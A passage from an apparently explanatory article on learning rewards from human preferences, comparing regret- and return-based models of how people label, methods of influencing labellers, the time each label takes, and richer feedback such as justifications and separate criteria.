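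The paper's main performance figure comes from 1,000 scripted labels, not from this person's. With those labels, the new method reached 88% of the return of a policy trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for an older method. Both figures are averages of three runs that varied a lot. There is no such figure for the policy trained on human labels. The labeller chose which version of that policy to fly, and it flew the loops on the real drone, but so did the policies from the other three set-ups. A vertical figure of eight is more telling, because the drone learned it from human labels alone.

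### What people judge when they compare segments

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people add up the reward within each segment. Knox and colleagues give an example where this seems wrong. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first segment has the higher return because only the second contains a penalty. Most people would prefer the second, as a regret-based model predicts, because the driver in the first is making a terrible mistake.

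On their delivery task, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's labels better than return did, and that learning with the regret model also tended to produce better policies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later used the same task with new participants in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A van receives a reward of −1 for each move on an ordinary road, +1 for a coin, +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. The participants learned these values before comparing any segments, so the true reward was known even though people gave the labels.

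In four control groups, where nobody tried to influence the answers, regret correctly predicted between 56% and 73% of the labels. Summed reward predicted between 49% and 60%, and did worse than regret in every group. Even regret got more than a quarter of the labels wrong in each group.

Nothing in these games was random, so regret was the same as the loss in expected return from the start of the segment to its end. A fifth control group played a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, where the two measures differ because a good decision can end badly. Regret predicted 66% of the labels and the loss in expected return predicted 68%, so it is unclear whether people were judging the decision or the outcome.

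People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people who know their answers will train a machine sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. The contractors who rewarded every attempt to overtake in Enduro may have been doing something similar.

### Why the wrong model can still work

If people don't compare returns, why do methods that assume they do work at all? *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Suppose people label by regret, while the algorithm fits a reward whose sum over a segment is meant to explain the labels. The sum that fits best is the negative of the regret, so up to a constant the algorithm learns

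$$\hat r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

which is the regret of a single step with its sign reversed. This quantity is called the *optimal advantage*.

On the grid where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal then gets 0 and a step away from it gets −2, so the agent can tell immediately which is better. It needs many episodes to learn this under the true reward.

In a deterministic task without discounting, the optimal advantage equals r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), where r is the true reward and s′ the next state. Mistaking this advantage for the reward therefore only adds potential shaping to the true reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. EPIC would treat the two rewards as equivalent, even though they would rank single steps differently. If all segments have equal length, the preferences still don't determine the constant added to each step's reward, so an agent could learn to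 put off reaching the goal.

### Getting people to fit the model

Researchers usually change the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the reverse and influenced how people answer, without changing the reward they had learned. They used three methods:

- **Display.** The screen showed each segment's return or regret next to the clip. This needs the true reward, so it only tests whether people can be swayed.
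- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback, and then labelled 50 new pairs without help.
- **Wording.** Only the question changed. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows the percentage of labels that matched the intended quantity.

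| Method | Intended quantity | People per group (influenced, control) | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording | Return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
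| | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Display and training both had clear effects. Rewording the question moved people towards return but not towards regret, which they were already using. In the version with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to expected return ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") instead made the answers fit regret significantly better. Good wording is evidently hard to predict, even though the candidate questions had been put to a vote.

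The significance tests compare individual labels, but each group had nine or ten people who gave about 50 labels each. One unusual participant can therefore shift a group's result, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Participants found the regret rule more natural than the return rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average, and those trained on return at 4.2. But regret was harder to calculate. When participants applied it to a second game, they reported more trouble concentrating than the return group did, and the training had no measurable effect on their labels.

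Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether labels that fit the model better also give a better reward. They fitted rewards to subsets of the labels and counted how often the resulting policy came within 10% of the best possible return, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. In most comparisons, the influenced labels did better than the control labels. The exception was the group trained on return. Its labels fitted the return model far better than the control group's did, but the return model learned worse policies from them. The same model learned good policies from the labels of people trained on regret.

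The likely reason is the constant that equal-length segments leave undetermined. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a segment that ended early. When the researchers added 50 program-labelled pairs in which one segment reached the goal early and the other did not, the return model did better on all three sets of labels. Labels that follow the assumed model perfectly are of limited use if the queries leave out informative comparisons. Regret-based labels avoid much of this problem because they contain information about what happens after the segment ends.

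Training also takes time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to pay $15 an hour, and paid $7.50 for sessions with training and $3.75 for those without, which implies that the sessions took about 30 and 15 minutes. At 50 labels per session, that is 36 seconds per label instead of 18, including the time spent learning the game. The extra 15 minutes would matter little for someone who gives thousands of labels, but it doubles the time needed to collect 50.

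### Counting minutes instead of labels

A label took three to five seconds in the 2017 study, about 16 seconds in the drone study including training time, and up to 36 seconds in the delivery task including the lessons. Collecting 1,000 labels can therefore take anywhere from under an hour to ten hours.

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) reports how long one labeller spent giving several kinds of feedback on the same car-racing game. A person first drove in a learned simulator of the game. The labeller then either rated single moments of these drives as good, neutral or unsafe, or compared 20-step clips. ReQueST, an older method, also uses ratings but generates its own clips. The table shows how much feedback went into each method's best model.

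| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, ReQueST | 1.7 | 3,675 | 102 |
| Ratings, clips from a person's driving | 1.7 | 2,205 | 61 |
| Preferences | 7.1 | 500 | 59 |
| Preferences with ties allowed | 7.4 | 500 | 62 |
| Preferences with justifications | 7.9 | 500 | 66 |

Preferences look more than four times as efficient as ratings of the same driver's clips when measured by number of answers. The two took about the same time, at 59 and 61 minutes, but preferences led to a clearly higher return.

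The total minutes leave out some human time. With ReQueST, the labeller also had to wait about four hours for the computer to generate clips. Five minutes of driving in the simulator replaced this wait. But all these methods need recordings to build the simulator, and the researchers drove 600 episodes to get them. If each took about 30 seconds, like the drives in the simulator, that adds five hours. Kazantzidis and colleagues assume that such recordings already exist, which is reasonable only for some machines.

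### Asking for more in each query

If labellers spend most of their time watching the clips, it makes sense to ask them more about each pair, such as a *justification*. The labeller first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, its target probability of being preferred is 1. If both are safe, the labeller picks the better one, whose target is only 0.75. Like STAR's softened labels, the lower target limits the gap in predicted returns, here to 1.1, so staying off the grass counts for more than driving fast.

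Justifications raised human effort by about 7%, from 62 to 66 minutes. The car trained with them left the road significantly less often than with either kind of plain preference, because it slowed down for bends. But its return was significantly lower than that of the car trained on preferences with ties. These tests compare ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

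*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets labellers name the criteria they use to compare trajectories. After watching two complete attempts at putting toast on a plate, a labeller might prefer the first for speed and the second for hygiene. A vision-language model learns a separate score for each criterion, and the policy receives all the scores as part of its instructions. At test time, users ask for high scores on the criteria that matter to them.

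Each of these labels took about 54% as long to give as one overall preference. But each pair of toast videos received five labels on average, so judging a pair took about 2.7 times as long. Torne and colleagues therefore compared their method with overall preferences twice, once using the same number of pairs and once using roughly the same number of labels. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task.

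| Task | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, about as many labels | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 43% | 19% | 81% |

Total effort probably did fall here. On the toast task, collecting the same number of overall preferences took nearly twice as much human time as labelling separate criteria, and the robot still succeeded far less often. Matching the number of labels would have taken too long on the shorts task, so the baseline got more labelling time instead. The cube task favours separate criteria by design, since an overall preference can't express which bowl the user will want next, but the advantage is just as clear on the toast task.

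Part of the gain comes from how the policy uses the labels. In a simulated task of putting two objects into boxes, separate criteria gave 84% success and the same number of overall preference labels gave 79%, a difference small enough to be noise. When the researchers averaged the criteria into one score and trained the policy by a different method, success fell to 18%. Keeping the criteria separate also leaves open how to weigh them against each other, because the labels do not determine how much extra speed would justify dropping a piece of toast. The team collected the preferences itself, so it is unclear how well people outside the team would choose criteria.

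Reasons in words are harder to assess, because Hwang and colleagues tested them with a program instead of people, and nobody measured how long they take to write. Adding reasons cut the number of labels tenfold in that test. If a plain comparison takes seven seconds, as in the racing game, a person could therefore spend up to 70 seconds on each label with a reason before the total time exceeded that of plain comparisons. Typing "the cube is larger" takes much less than that, but working out which reason will help the algorithm might not.

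Ranking four clips could take less viewing time than comparing them in pairs. A ranking shows each clip once, while the five comparisons it can replace show ten clips in total. Whether this saves a person any effort depends on how often they replay clips because they have forgotten the first by the time they reach the fourth. The gains that Katkuri and colleagues report came from an AI model's rankings, so they don't show whether ranking saves people effort.

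### Where people and programs differ

Kazantzidis and colleagues had a second person label the same 600 pairs with justifications. Both people skipped 172 of them, often because the learned simulator had produced garbled images. Where both answered, they disagreed on only 2% of the pairs that showed something unsafe, but on 23% of the rest. B-Pref's mistake teacher, which is wrong on a random tenth of pairs, therefore imitates these two labellers poorly. Its stochastic teacher is closer to them because it errs mostly on pairs with nearly equal reward.

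But some of these disagreements came from different standards rather than errors. The second person treated driving along the edge of the grass as mostly safe, while the first marked such clips as unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's labels drove closer to the edge. More labels from either person would have reinforced that person's standard. This kind of disagreement can't arise with a scripted teacher unless the experimenter programs in a second reward.

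The best-performing method may also change when people, rather than a script, provide the labels. In the pilot study by Shin and colleagues, ensemble disagreement had the highest average return on a maze with scripted labels, but not on the same maze with human labels.

Who the labellers are also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited theirs online and discarded the data of 19 out of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 out of 60 in the wording experiment, because these people had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. The researchers could identify them because they had taught everyone a reward under which nobody should prefer hitting a sheep. But this meant that participants were applying a reward they had just learned rather than expressing their own wishes. The drone's labeller did express their own wishes, and the only check on the result was that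 same person's opinion of the flight.
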